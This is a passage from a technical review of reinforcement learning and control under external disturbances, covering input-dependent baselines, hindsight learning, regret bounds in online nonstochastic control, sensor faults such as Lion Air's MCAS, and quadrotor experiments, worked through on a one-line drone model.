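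The paper's load-balancing example is such a case. Jobs arrive at random times, most of them small and a few enormous, and the controller sends each one to one of two equally fast servers. It observes only the lengths of the two queues. The best rule is to choose the shorter queue, but training with the ordinary baseline had difficulty producing this rule because a burst of large jobs makes any decision look bad. The input-dependent baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in tests by 33 percent. The finished controller had no more information than before, so the whole gain came from better training.

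### Replaying one input sequence

Predicting the return from a long input sequence is a hard learning problem. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network that read the sequence, but it brought no significant improvement. They succeeded by running the controller several times under the same recorded input. Because the disturbance is the same in every run, differences between the returns come from the actions and any remaining randomness.

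The simpler version trains on only ten input sequences, with a separate value network to predict the return for each. Ten sequences may be too few to prepare a controller for new ones, so the other version uses model-agnostic meta-learning. For each new sequence, it adapts a copy of one shared value network to half of the runs, uses that copy to compute the baseline for the other half, and then repeats the process with the halves swapped. Without this split, a run's own return would influence its baseline, which would bring back the bias that the proof rules out.

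A simulator can repeat a gust exactly, and so can a test rig that applies recorded forces to a real robot. Mao and colleagues leave open the case of outdoor wind, which doesn't repeat.

They tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker in a wind that pushed it forward or backward. The force started between −1 and 1, changed by a random amount at each step and could reach 10 in either direction. The walker measured the current wind with a force sensor. They also trained HalfCheetah to run over floating tiles whose properties it could not observe, and a robot arm to follow a randomly moving target. In 100 test episodes with new input sequences, the input-dependent baselines raised the reward by between 25 percent and a factor of three, depending on the task. The walker learned to lean into a headwind and quickly put its leg forward. The version with a shared value network eventually did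 better than the one with ten separate networks.

When the team removed the walker's force sensor, rewards fell slightly overall, but the input-dependent baseline still improved training and the shared network again did best. But the simulated wind drifts from step to step, and a sensor could matter more in sudden gusts. Engineers can add the same baseline to adversarial or adaptive training, since it changes only how actions are judged.

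### Removing rewards that no action can change

In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) remove noise from the reward. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the exogenous state and a part that also depends on the actions, and they train the controller on the second part alone. A controller that is optimal for the second part is also optimal for the whole reward, because actions can't change the first part.

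Their main test was on a cellular network. The controller sets the signal level at which phones may switch to another frequency band, and its penalty is the percentage of users with low bandwidth, which depends heavily on how many people are using the network. The team built a simulator from five days of hourly data covering 105 cells. With the reduced reward, learning converged in 165 steps. Ordinary learning had made 73 percent of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

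Removing a noisy term does not always help. If B₁ is the exogenous part of the return and B₂ the remainder, estimating the value of a controller from the remainder takes fewer episodes only when

Var(B₁) > −2 Cov(B₁, B₂)

The condition fails if the two parts tend to cancel each other, since removing one leaves the fluctuations of the other uncancelled. Dietterich and colleagues built a task that violates the condition, with 0.235 on its left side and 0.388 on its right, and a learner given the true split learned more slowly than ordinary training. Their method also requires a reward that separates into a sum. Waiting times in a queue usually don't separate this way, because the delay from a burst of jobs depends on where the controller sent the earlier ones. The input-dependent baseline doesn't require a separable reward.

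More recent theory supports using this structure. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves a bound on regret, the reward a learner loses while it is still learning. The leading terms of the bound depend on the number of exogenous states and not on the size of the rest of the state space. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the number of exogenous states.

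### Hindsight learning

In some systems, engineers know everything except the future inputs. A cloud operator knows how much memory a virtual machine will take up on a server but not which requests will arrive next. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri et al., 2022) uses this knowledge to replay past requests under different decisions. At each state in a replay, an optimizer uses the rest of the recording to calculate the best return still possible after each available action. A neural network trains on these returns. In operation, it receives only past and current requests.

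A small example in the paper shows why the network should learn the scores and not copy the optimizer's decisions. A sailor must choose a route before knowing the wind, and the trip takes the following time:

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 49% | 100 | 1 |
| West | 51% | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

In hindsight, route 1 is the better choice 51 percent of the time, so a controller that copied the most frequent decision would take it. But route 1 takes 48 time units longer on average than route 2. A controller that averaged the scores over both winds would correctly choose route 2.

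Averaged scores can still mislead when there are later decisions, because the optimizer makes those decisions using information the controller won't have. Suppose a controller can take 6 points now, or wait and earn 10 points if it guesses a coin toss correctly. Waiting is worth 5 points on average, but an optimizer given the result of the toss values it at 10 and recommends it. Sinclair and colleagues call the error in such comparisons hindsight bias. They prove that the method can lose no more reward than the sum of this bias along the controller's path, and that the loss stays constant in some packing problems, however long they run. In other problems it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

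The team tested the method in a simulation of 80 servers, using requests recorded in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The aim was to keep as few servers running as possible. The table shows the average number of servers saved compared with best fit, a common rule that puts each virtual machine on the server where it leaves the least unused capacity.

| Method | Servers saved |
|---|---|
| Optimizer that knows all future requests | 4.96 |
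| Hindsight learning, two versions | 4.33 and 3.71 |
| Policy gradient with Mao and colleagues' baseline | −0.06 |
| Three other reinforcement learning methods | −0.50 to −0.64 |

The input-dependent baseline closed most of the gap between ordinary reinforcement learning and the simple rule, but only hindsight learning beat the rule. In further simulations with data from five clusters over 44 days, hindsight learning had a statistically significant lead in three, and in the weakest it saved just 0.02 servers.

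These gains require known equations and an optimizer that can solve a whole recorded episode, and server allocation has both. For a walking robot, finding the best sequence of joint movements for a recorded wind is itself difficult, so the input-dependent baseline is easier to apply. Inventory control is closer to the server case, with customer demand as the exogenous input, as *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) sets out. If the known equations are also differentiable, a program can calculate the gradient directly by replaying stored inputs, without trying random actions. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) relies on this option.

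### When replaying the same input does not help

Sinclair and colleagues also argue that trying both routes in the same wind makes the comparison more precise, because trip times on different routes usually rise and fall together. In their own table, however, the times move in opposite directions. With n recorded winds, an engineer could try one route in half of them and the other route in the rest, or replay all n on both routes. Using the table's averages, the variance of the estimated difference is 2,499/n either way, so replaying doesn't make the comparison more precise. The input-dependent baseline wouldn't help either. A sailor who picks a route at random has an expected trip time of 50.5 in both winds, so knowing the wind doesn't change the baseline.

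Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, give a general condition. They call the variation that the environment causes regardless of the action luck, with standard deviation σ_luck, and they measure how strongly an action's advantage depends on the environment by σ_inter. Their method compares m runs that share the same randomness. It has a lower variance than m independent runs whenever

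σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter

With four runs, luck must be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. In the sailing example, luck is zero. A gust meets the condition if it reduces a drone's performance by about the same amount whichever way the drone steers, but not if it turns the best choice on calm days into the worst on windy days. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which analyzes paired runs for agents built on language models, likewise gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance.

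Kim and colleagues also address inputs that nobody can replay. They train an image-generating model on recorded play of a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. For each recorded step, they work out which random numbers would have made the model produce it, then rerun the model with those numbers and a different action. This changes the dinosaur's movement but keeps the obstacles the same. Controllers trained this way hit 3.8 percent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 percent for controllers trained on newly generated obstacles. The 7.9 percent figure had a spread of 14.1 percentage points over fifteen training runs, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference.

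Even in a simulator, restarting the random number generator from the same seed may not reproduce the same disturbance. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes an epidemic simulation in which one additional infection uses up extra random numbers, so every later event receives a different number. In a load balancer, a changed decision could change the sizes of all later jobs in the same way. Builders can prevent this by storing the arrival times and job sizes and replaying them instead of reusing the seed.

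### Acting on a forecast

A forecast gives the controller time to prepare for a disturbance that its actuators can't fully counter. Without one, the drone that can correct 1.5 meters per step withstands a gust that pushes it 2 meters per step for six steps before it reaches its safe limit of 3 meters. With two steps' warning, it can first move 3 meters upwind, and then the same gust takes twelve steps to carry it to the opposite limit. But if the gust comes from the other direction, the drone is already at the edge and leaves the safe region in the first step.

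Planners often forecast future inputs and then treat the forecast as certain. In the sailing example, the most likely wind is west, and route 1 is one time unit faster in a west wind. A planner that relies on this forecast chooses route 1 and loses an average of 48 time units. Planning over many possible winds, weighted by their probabilities, avoids this mistake.

Forecasts also lose accuracy at the short time scales where some controllers would benefit most from them. Sinclair and colleagues report that demand for virtual machines follows regular daily and weekly patterns but has extreme fluctuations over short periods. A forecast based on the regular patterns could help an operator decide how many servers to switch on in the morning, but would help little in deciding where to place the next request.

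### Inputs that react and inputs that change

In video streaming, engineers can easily mistake a reactive input for an exogenous one. A video player chooses the quality of each few-second piece of video based on how fast data is arriving, and researchers often test new players by replaying recorded download speeds. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) point out in *CausalSim* that the speed depends on the player's choices. A connection takes time to reach the available capacity, so a player that requests small, low-quality pieces may record a lower speed than the line could deliver.

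The team compared such a replay's predictions with results from a real deployment on Puffer, an experimental streaming service. The replay predicted that playback would stall 1.34 times as often with an existing algorithm they had tuned as with a rival algorithm. In real use it stalled 0.7 times as often, so the replay had reversed the ranking. Their own simulator estimates the hidden condition of the network, which doesn't depend on the player, and calculates the speed that each choice would have produced. It needs data from a trial that assigned several algorithms to users at random. Its errors in predicting stalls were at most 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for the replay. Mao and colleagues had used network bandwidth as the exogenous input in one of their tests, which is reasonable for a line's capacity but not for the speed a particular player achieves on it.

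The distribution of an exogenous input can also change after training. Mao and colleagues mention that a load balancer may learn to reserve some servers for small jobs. If customers later send mostly large ones, those servers stand idle while the other queues grow, even though every measurement is correct. In the Azure test, Sinclair and colleagues trained their controllers on the first half of a month of requests and tested them on the second half, so the test would not show how the controllers cope with a different season or a new type of customer.

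One response is to retrain the controller during operation. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (2023) studies this when the measured input may change in any way and no simulator is available, but bad actions carry no penalty for a short period at the start. A server operator might be able to provide such a period on spare machines, but a drone in the air has no such period, so its operators need to compare incoming measurements with the training data and restrict flying when the two no longer match.

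### When the measurement is wrong

Feedforward corrects for whatever the sensor reports. If the sensor is stuck at an old value, the controller keeps countering a wind that has stopped, which disturbs the system. If the sensor is late, the correction can double the disturbance from a fast gust. Someone who falsifies the reading can choose the error, which, unlike the wind, is limited only by the largest value the sensor can report. Training with simulated sensor faults and capping readings at the disturbance bound reduce these risks, but neither method enables the controller to identify which readings are true.

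Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after an automatic system acted on a false measurement. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. According to Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation attributed the crash to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The system, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air appeared too steep. It relied on a single sensor for this angle, "making it vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor", according to the final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the sensor was miscalibrated and that maintenance staff had not noticed.

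MCAS activated repeatedly on the false readings. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing, following US regulators' guidance, had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but the crew took longer. The investigators listed nine contributing factors, so the sensor was only part of the cause.

A neural network that depends on one wind sensor has the same weakness as MCAS, although engineers wrote MCAS's rules by hand and it measured the aircraft's angle to the air rather than a disturbance. The weakness is harder to spot in a neural network because nobody can read from its weights how strongly it will react to a false value.

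Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both of the aircraft's angle sensors, as World of Aviation reported. Comparing two sensors can reveal that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if only one fails. On a drone, the disturbance observer from adaptive control can take that role without extra hardware, because it infers the wind from the drone's motion. Its estimate comes too late to counter a sudden gust, but soon enough to expose a wind sensor that has been stuck for several seconds.

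## What each approach guarantees, worked through on one small system

The one-line system is simple enough to calculate exactly what each approach guarantees and what it takes for granted. Suppose that the wind moves the drone by at most 0.4 meters per step, so the disturbance bound W is 0.4. The drone is safe up to 0.6 meters from its mark, so the safe limit L is 0.6. It starts on its mark, and the controller knows its position exactly. As before,

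x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

### Three rules for the same drone

The worst-case rule, u(t) = −x(t), leaves x(t+1) = w(t), so the drone is never more than 0.4 meters from the mark. No rule that acts without measuring the wind in advance can guarantee a smaller error, because an adversary that knows the controller's correction can always push the drone 0.4 meters farther from the mark.

The adaptive rule adds a disturbance observer without smoothing (α = 1), so it expects the next push to equal the last one:

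u(t) = −x(t) − w(t−1), which gives x(t+1) = w(t) − w(t−1)

On the first step, the rule has no estimate and acts like the worst-case rule. After that, a constant push leaves no error, and a wind that changes by at most 0.05 meters per step leaves an error of at most 0.05 meters. But if the wind alternates between +0.4 and −0.4 meters, the rule always corrects in the wrong direction, and the drone ends up 0.8 meters off, which is unsafe. From the bound W alone, a designer can conclude only that the error is at most 2W. To call the rule safe, the designer must also show that the wind never changes by more than 0.6 meters from one step to the next.

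The measuring rule is feedforward control with a sensor reading m(t):

u(t) = −x(t) − m(t), which gives x(t+1) = w(t) − m(t)

If the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.05, the drone is never more than 0.05 meters off, even in an alternating wind. But if the sensor sticks at +0.4 while the wind blows at −0.4, the drone is 0.8 meters off at every step.

An error of up to 0.05 meters in the position reading raises the worst-case rule's limit from 0.4 to 0.45 meters and the measuring rule's from 0.05 to 0.1 meters. The same error can add 0.15 meters under the adaptive rule, because that rule uses position readings to estimate the wind as well as to correct the drift.

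### A late sensor and a broken bound

If the wind sensor is perfect except for being one step late, its reading is m(t) = w(t−1), and the measuring rule gives the command −x(t) − w(t−1). This is the same command the adaptive rule gives, so the two controllers perform identically on this system. A builder considering a real sensor should compare its total delay with the estimator's, because a sensor that takes a full step adds no information to the position readings.

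Now suppose the bound is wrong and a constant push of 0.7 arrives. The worst-case rule leaves the drone 0.7 meters off at every step, so it fails at every step. The adaptive rule fails on the first step and has no error afterwards. The measuring rule doesn't fail, as long as the sensor can register 0.7. Even if the designer had capped the sensor's readings at 0.4 to guard against faults, the error would be only 0.3.

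The adaptive rule needs strong motors to recover this quickly. On its second step, it must both undo a drift of 0.7 meters and cancel the next push, which requires a correction of 1.4 meters. The measuring rule's corrections are never much larger than 0.7 meters.

The table gives the drone's distance from its mark in meters. The wind sensor is accurate to 0.05 except where a row describes a fault.

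| Disturbance | Worst-case rule | Adaptive rule | Measuring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 on the first step, then 0 | At most 0.05 |
| Wind within the bound, changing by at most 0.05 per step | At most 0.4 | At most 0.05 after the first step | At most 0.05 |
| Push alternating between +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 after the first step (unsafe) | At most 0.05 |
| The same alternating push, wind sensor one step late | 0.4 | 0.8 after the first step (unsafe) | 0.8 after the first step (unsafe) |
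| Constant push of −0.4, wind sensor stuck at +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 on the first step, then 0 | 0.8 at every step (unsafe) |
| Constant push of 0.7 | 0.7 at every step (unsafe) | 0.7 on the first step (unsafe), then 0 | At most 0.05 |

Every rule is unsafe in at least one row. The worst-case rule depends on the bound, the adaptive rule on how fast the wind changes, and the measuring rule on the sensor. A builder has to decide which of these assumptions the evidence supports best. Capping the extra correction can make the adaptive and measuring rules safe in more rows, but it increases their error in easy conditions.

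### The same assumptions in learned controllers

When a neural network replaces the rule, the error can no longer be written as a short formula in w, but each approach still relies on its assumption and usually needs another.

On the one-line system, the worst push is obvious. For a walking robot, a learning algorithm has to find the worst push and may miss it, so adversarial training also assumes that the adversary has learned its task well. This is why Lee and Lee don't claim an H-infinity guarantee for CoDRA. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (2020) reviews several robust training methods and notes that none has a theoretical guarantee for the trained controller. The paper's own guarantee is for the adversary, an algorithm that searches for harmful disturbances.

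Using an adaptive network means assuming that current conditions resemble those in training and change slowly. Neural-Fly's stability proof also relies on training that limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input. O'Connell and colleagues sought exponential convergence because asymptotic stability, which only ensures that errors eventually vanish, doesn't guarantee robustness to disturbances.

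The input-driven approach assumes that disturbance readings are correct and on time if the controller acts on them. If training uses a recording of the disturbance, the approach assumes that the disturbance is exogenous, meaning that the controller's actions don't affect it.

| Approach | Assumption | What researchers have proved | For which systems | What they have only observed in deep networks |
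|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | The disturbance stays within the bound, and the adversary finds the worst one | A limit on cost per unit of disturbance energy; convergence of training to the best worst-case controller | Linear systems with quadratic costs; finite lists of states | Better scores under pushes and changed masses, mostly in simulation |
| Adaptive | Conditions change slowly and resemble training | The error shrinks to a limit of unknown size (Neural-Fly) | Drones that follow the standard equations of motion, with a fixed network and a few adapted coefficients | RMA's walks over oily plastic and under heavy loads |
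| Input-driven, reading used in operation | The reading is correct and on time | The error equals the measurement error | The one-line system and others in which the command can cancel the disturbance exactly | A simulated walker that leans into a measured headwind |
| Input-driven, recording used in training | The disturbance is exogenous | The baseline doesn't bias the gradient | Any system with an exogenous input, including one with a neural network as controller | Rewards between 25 percent and three times higher in simulation |

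### A guarantee about training is not one about behavior

The approach in the last row of the table covers the widest range of systems, but its guarantee applies only to the training updates, not to how the finished controller behaves. Mao and colleagues prove that the average update points toward a higher expected return. Even a controller with the highest possible expected return can be unsafe.

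Suppose a designer trains a rule of the form u = −kx on the drone, with a cost of x² + u² per step. In training, each push is +0.4 or −0.4 at random. The wind is exogenous, so the theorem applies, and with enough data the gain k settles at 0.618, the exact optimum for this cost. But the cost doesn't include the safe limit, and with that gain the drone is beyond the limit in about 14 percent of the training steps. In a steady wind of 0.4, which is within the bound, it crosses the limit on the third step and stays about 0.65 meters off.

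A guarantee about behavior must hold for the running controller under every disturbance in some set. The worst-case rule has such a guarantee, however the rule was derived. If |w(t)| ≤ 0.4 at every step, then |x(t)| ≤ 0.4 at every step.

### Regret under adversarial disturbances

Online nonstochastic control offers a guarantee for controllers that keep learning while they run. "Nonstochastic" means that the theory assumes no probability distribution for the disturbance, so an adversary may choose it. Hazan and Singh (2022) explain in *Introduction to Online Control* that the best controller can't be defined in advance because it depends on what the adversary does. The theory therefore compares the learning controller with the best one in hindsight from some class.

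Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, consider a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t) with known matrices A and B and disturbances no larger than W. The cost c_t may change from step to step but must be convex, which means that it curves upward like a bowl. The controller learns each cost and disturbance only after it has acted. Its regret over T steps is

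regret = Σ c_t(x(t), u(t)) − min over K of Σ c_t(x_K(t), u_K(t))

where x_K and u_K are the states and actions that the fixed rule u = −Kx would have produced under the same disturbances. Agarwal and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most proportional to W²√T log T. Since √T log T grows more slowly than T, the average extra cost per step shrinks toward zero as the flight gets longer.

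Their controller is a close relative of the adaptive rule. It works out past disturbances from the drone's motion and combines them with a fixed, stable feedback rule:

u(t) = −Kx(t) + M₁w(t−1) + M₂w(t−2) + … + M_H w(t−H)

Here H is the number of past disturbances it remembers. For the drone, take K = 1 and a memory of one push. The result is x(t+1) = w(t) + M w(t−1), so M = 0 is the worst-case rule and M = −1 is the adaptive rule. The algorithm doesn't commit to either and adjusts M after every step in the direction that would have lowered the last cost. If the cost is x², the adjustment is

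M ← M − 2η x(t+1) w(t−1)

where the step size η is proportional to 1/√T. The drift is a linear function of M, so the cost is convex in M and these small adjustments can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The drift isn't a linear function of the feedback gain K, which is why the algorithm leaves K alone.

*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) later improved the bound with an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of T. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2020) drops the assumption that the controller knows the system's equation, and its algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3). That algorithm must first send test commands to estimate A and B, which carries its own risk on a real machine.

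Regret also puts a price on caution. Agarwal and colleagues call H-infinity control "overly pessimistic". Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, calculate the cost of this pessimism on linear systems. They compare the H-infinity controller with one that knows every future disturbance, and prove that the extra cost is at most

k₁‖Δw‖ + k₂‖Δw‖²

where Δw is the difference between the actual disturbance and the worst one, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) combines the two ideas by looking for the controller with the lowest worst-case regret, instead of the lowest worst-case cost, per unit of disturbance energy.

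### Low regret with unsafe steps

Regret adds up costs over a whole flight, so a long run of good steps can outweigh a few dangerous ones. For example, suppose the drone with a memory of one push flies for 10,000 steps with η = 0.01. The wind is a steady 0.4 for the first half of the flight, then alternates between −0.4 and +0.4 for the rest.

During the first half, M falls from 0 to almost exactly −1, and the drift disappears. When the wind starts to alternate, the drone is suddenly 0.8 meters off. The algorithm then raises M and the drift slowly shrinks, but the drone spends 90 steps beyond its safe limit. Once M approaches +1, the controller anticipates every reversal and the drift disappears again.

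The learning controller's total cost, measured by x², is about 125. The best fixed rule in hindsight, u = −x, has a cost of 0.16 per step, or 1,600 in total, so the learning controller's regret is about −1,475. That would satisfy any regret bound, even though the learning controller was unsafe for 90 steps and the fixed rule was safe throughout.

A longer flight makes the regret guarantee look better even though it contains more unsafe steps. Over a million steps with η = 0.001, the same pattern of wind produces about 900 unsafe steps. That is 0.09 percent of the flight, down from 0.9 percent on the shorter one, but a single unsafe step can crash a drone flying next to a wall.

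*Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under some technical conditions, a linear feedback rule whose regret grows at most in proportion to T returns a linear system to its target once the disturbances stop. This is a much weaker property than staying within a safe limit. With a gain of 0.618, the drone returns to its mark when the wind drops, but a steady wind of 0.4 still takes it past 0.6 meters.

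Even the stability result requires every step's cost to reflect how far off the system is. Karapetyan and colleagues show that the result can fail if later costs count for less, as they do in most reinforcement learning. Suppose the drone's swings grow by 10 percent per step. The cost x² then grows by 21 percent per step, but with a discount factor of 0.8, each step adds only 0.8 × 1.21 = 0.968 times as much to the total as the one before. The discounted total is finite although the drone is out of control. With a more common discount factor of 0.99, the total can still be finite when the swings grow by up to 0.5 percent per step.

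The benchmark can also be too easy. Hebbar and Langbort (2025), in *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control*, point out that a rule of the form u = −Kx always steers toward zero, even when the lowest cost is somewhere else. If the drone should hover half a meter to one side of its mark in still air, every stable rule of this form settles on the mark instead. A controller that made the same mistake would have almost no regret. They propose the best constant command as the benchmark and give an algorithm whose regret against it grows as √T. This fixes the comparison, but a controller with a good total cost can still perform badly at its worst step.

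### Regret bounds that include a safe limit

To get both low regret and safety, researchers have to build the limit into the algorithm. Li, Das and Li (2020), in *Online Optimal Control with Affine Constraints*, call a controller safe only if its states and actions stay within their limits for every disturbance up to the bound. Their algorithm learns as before but considers only weights M that pass this test. On the drone with a memory of one push, the largest possible drift is (1 + |M|) × 0.4, so the test is

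(1 + |M|) × 0.4 ≤ 0.6, or |M| ≤ 0.5

In the 10,000-step flight, this restriction raises the total cost from about 125 to about 450, which is still less than a third of the benchmark's. The drone never exceeds 0.6 meters.

On larger systems, the algorithm's formula for the state is only approximate because it ignores the distant past and treats recent weights as constant. Li and colleagues therefore tighten the limits by a buffer. A larger buffer makes violations less likely but raises the regret. They prove that a buffer of the right size gives both safety and a regret that grows roughly as √T. The proof covers linear systems whose equation, limits and disturbance bound are known. A push of 0.7 would break this guarantee on the first step, as it does for the worst-case rule.

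Sometimes the limits are unknown until the controller has acted, for example when pedestrians move into a robot's path. Liu, Yang and Ying (2023), in *Online Nonstochastic Control with Adversarial and Static Constraints*, accept that some violations are then unavoidable and measure them separately from regret. A soft measure lets a step with room to spare offset a violation, while a hard measure adds up only the violations. If the limit is 0.6 meters and the drone is 0.8 meters off in one step and 0.4 in the next, the soft total is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and the hard total is 0.2. Liu and colleagues consider the soft measure suitable for delays in cloud computing and the hard one for a drone's power limit. For general convex costs, they prove that the hard total over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average violation shrinks to zero but the total can still grow large. A machine can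 therefore exceed its limits even when its algorithm has "sublinear constraint violation".

Safety is harder to guarantee when the system's equation is unknown, because the controller must act safely before it has learned what its commands do. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) gives an algorithm for x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where a and b are unknown. With high probability, the algorithm stays safe throughout and its regret grows roughly as √T. The disturbance must be random with a known distribution, so the result doesn't cover an adversary. "Safe" refers to the expected next position, before the random disturbance is added. If the disturbance has a maximum size, a designer can translate this into a limit on the actual position. Normally distributed disturbances have no maximum, so the position will eventually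 exceed any fixed limit.

Schiffer and Janson's result covers a system hardly larger than the drone in these examples. Earlier algorithms handled more dimensions, but their regret grew as T^(2/3) and they required bounded disturbances. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (Zhou, Song and Tzoumas, 2023) gives an algorithm for nonlinear systems that respects changing limits, such as those needed to avoid collisions, under bounded disturbances such as gusts. The paper bounds the algorithm's regret against a controller that knows every disturbance in advance. The systems must be control-affine, meaning that doubling a command doubles its effect in any given state.

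Less of this theory covers neural networks. Liu and colleagues cite one regret analysis for a neural network controller. The analysis approximates a very wide network as nearly linear in its weights. It includes no limits on the state, so it can't show whether the drone stays within 0.6 meters of its mark.

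## Experiments that compare or combine the approaches

Few of the proofs cover neural networks, so choosing between the approaches requires experiments that run them on the same machine under the same conditions. Such experiments can also show whether two approaches work better together than either does alone.

### A walker in wind, with and without each method

Mao and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind in 2018 on their simulated walker. In one, they combined adversarial training with the input-dependent baseline, which compares the result of each action with what the controller normally achieves in the same wind. They kept the randomly drifting wind and added noise of about the same size. An adversary trained as in RARL controlled the strength and direction of this noise. They trained four controllers, one with neither method, two with a different method each and one with both.

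The adversary improved test rewards with either baseline, and it helped most in the worst episodes. The input-dependent baseline gave a large improvement with or without the adversary. The two methods complement each other because an adversary makes training noisier and the baseline counters that noise. Mao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone can't produce good controllers if the adversary's noise varies a lot.

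An adversary that observes the walker reacts to its movements, so the adversary's noise is not exogenous. The proof that the baseline leaves the gradient unbiased therefore doesn't cover a baseline that receives this noise. When reusing this design, the safe choice is to record and replay only the drifting wind and to treat the frozen adversary as part of the simulator.

In the other experiment, the team trained controllers with and without the baseline, and tested each with and without adaptation. For adaptation, they used model-agnostic meta-learning, with ten gradient steps to specialize the controller to each wind sequence. They tested on 100 new sequences. Adaptation improved the rewards, and the baseline improved them with or without adaptation. With the baseline, the controller already walked well before the first of the ten steps.

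Rapid Motor Adaptation adapts within half a second, but here the walker had to practice in each wind sequence before being tested in the same sequence, which isn't possible in outdoor wind. Mao and colleagues also point out that their training and test winds came from the same distribution, whereas adaptation is most useful when operating conditions differ from those in training.

The study does not compare adversarial training with adaptation or combine all three approaches. Both experiments use a single task, and the study reports the results only as curves. The evidence for the baseline is broader. With PPO instead of TRPO as the training algorithm, the baseline still raised rewards on the walker, the cheetah and the robot arm, by between 42 percent and a factor of 3.5.

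### Randomization and adaptation on a real drone

Domain randomization did worse than no randomization in a hardware comparison by Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026). In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained several controllers for the Crazyflie, a 31.5-gram quadrotor. One controller trained without disturbances. The domain-randomized controller trained under random torques and random forces of up to 0.1 newtons, about a third of the drone's weight. The adaptive controller trained under the same disturbances but received the true forces and torques as inputs.

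The real drone has no sensor for these forces and torques, so a recurrent network estimates them, much as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. The network uses the last 64 observations, including the power sent to each motor, and was trained on about 60,000 simulated flights. The table gives the typical position error in centimeters while the real drone hovered with a payload at its center.

| Controller | No payload | 7.5% of drone's mass | 15% | 25% |
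|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without disturbances | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Domain randomization | 11.1 | Not flown | Not flown | Not flown |
| Adaptive, with forces calculated from the known payload | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Adaptive, with estimated forces | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The domain-randomized controller shook so badly that the team considered it unsafe to fly with a payload, so they compared randomization with adaptation only in hovering without one. They attribute the shaking to training with strong disturbances at every step, which makes a controller keep overcorrecting for small sensor errors.

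Saj and colleagues conclude that real-time adaptation is "fundamentally required" for stable flight. Their results contradict this, because the controller trained without disturbances carried every payload and doesn't adapt either.

The adaptive controller with estimated forces also had two aids outside its network. The team calibrated the estimates with three short flights and added a correction that sums the altitude error over time and adjusts the estimated vertical force until the error disappears. Conventional controllers often include this kind of correction, which can keep a heavier drone from sinking without any learning. It may also explain why the estimated forces gave better results than the calculated ones in three of the four columns. A fairer test would give every controller the same altitude correction.

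Only the adaptive controller was tested with a swinging load, a 4.7-gram weight on a thread. Its error on a figure eight grew from 5.5 centimeters at 15 seconds per lap to 14.1 centimeters at 3 seconds per lap. At the faster speed, the drone lagged behind its intended path by a tenth of a second. The experiment included no wind and no adversarially trained controller.

### How much randomization helps before it harms

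Domain randomization worked much better in another study of almost the same drone. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) measured the properties of a newer Crazyflie, built a simulator from them, and trained controllers with different amounts of randomization. At full randomization, the drone's mass varied by up to 10 percent, its inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20 percent, and its center of gravity by up to a centimeter. They also added errors of up to 15 degrees to the orientation readings.

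| Controller | Average distance from target | Variation in motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 28.5 cm | 0.020 |
| Half the ranges | 10.0 cm | 0.025 |
| Full ranges | 4.3 cm | 0.020 |
| 1.5 times the ranges | 7.1 cm | 0.055 |
| Conventional controller supplied with the drone | 2.8 cm | 0.023 |

With the full randomization ranges, a drone controlled by a network that never updates an estimate of the disturbance hovered within about 4 centimeters of its target. With too little randomization, the drone flew level but at the wrong height, probably because its real mass and thrust differed slightly from the simulated ones. Too much randomization made its motor commands vary almost three times as much, a milder form of the shaking that Saj and colleagues saw.

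The one-line system offers an explanation for both faults. Suppose that each position reading has a random error with standard deviation s. In each training episode a steady wind blows, and its strength varies between episodes with mean 0 and standard deviation D. A controller with gain k, which can't estimate the wind, has an average squared drift of

D²/k² + s² · k/(2 − k)

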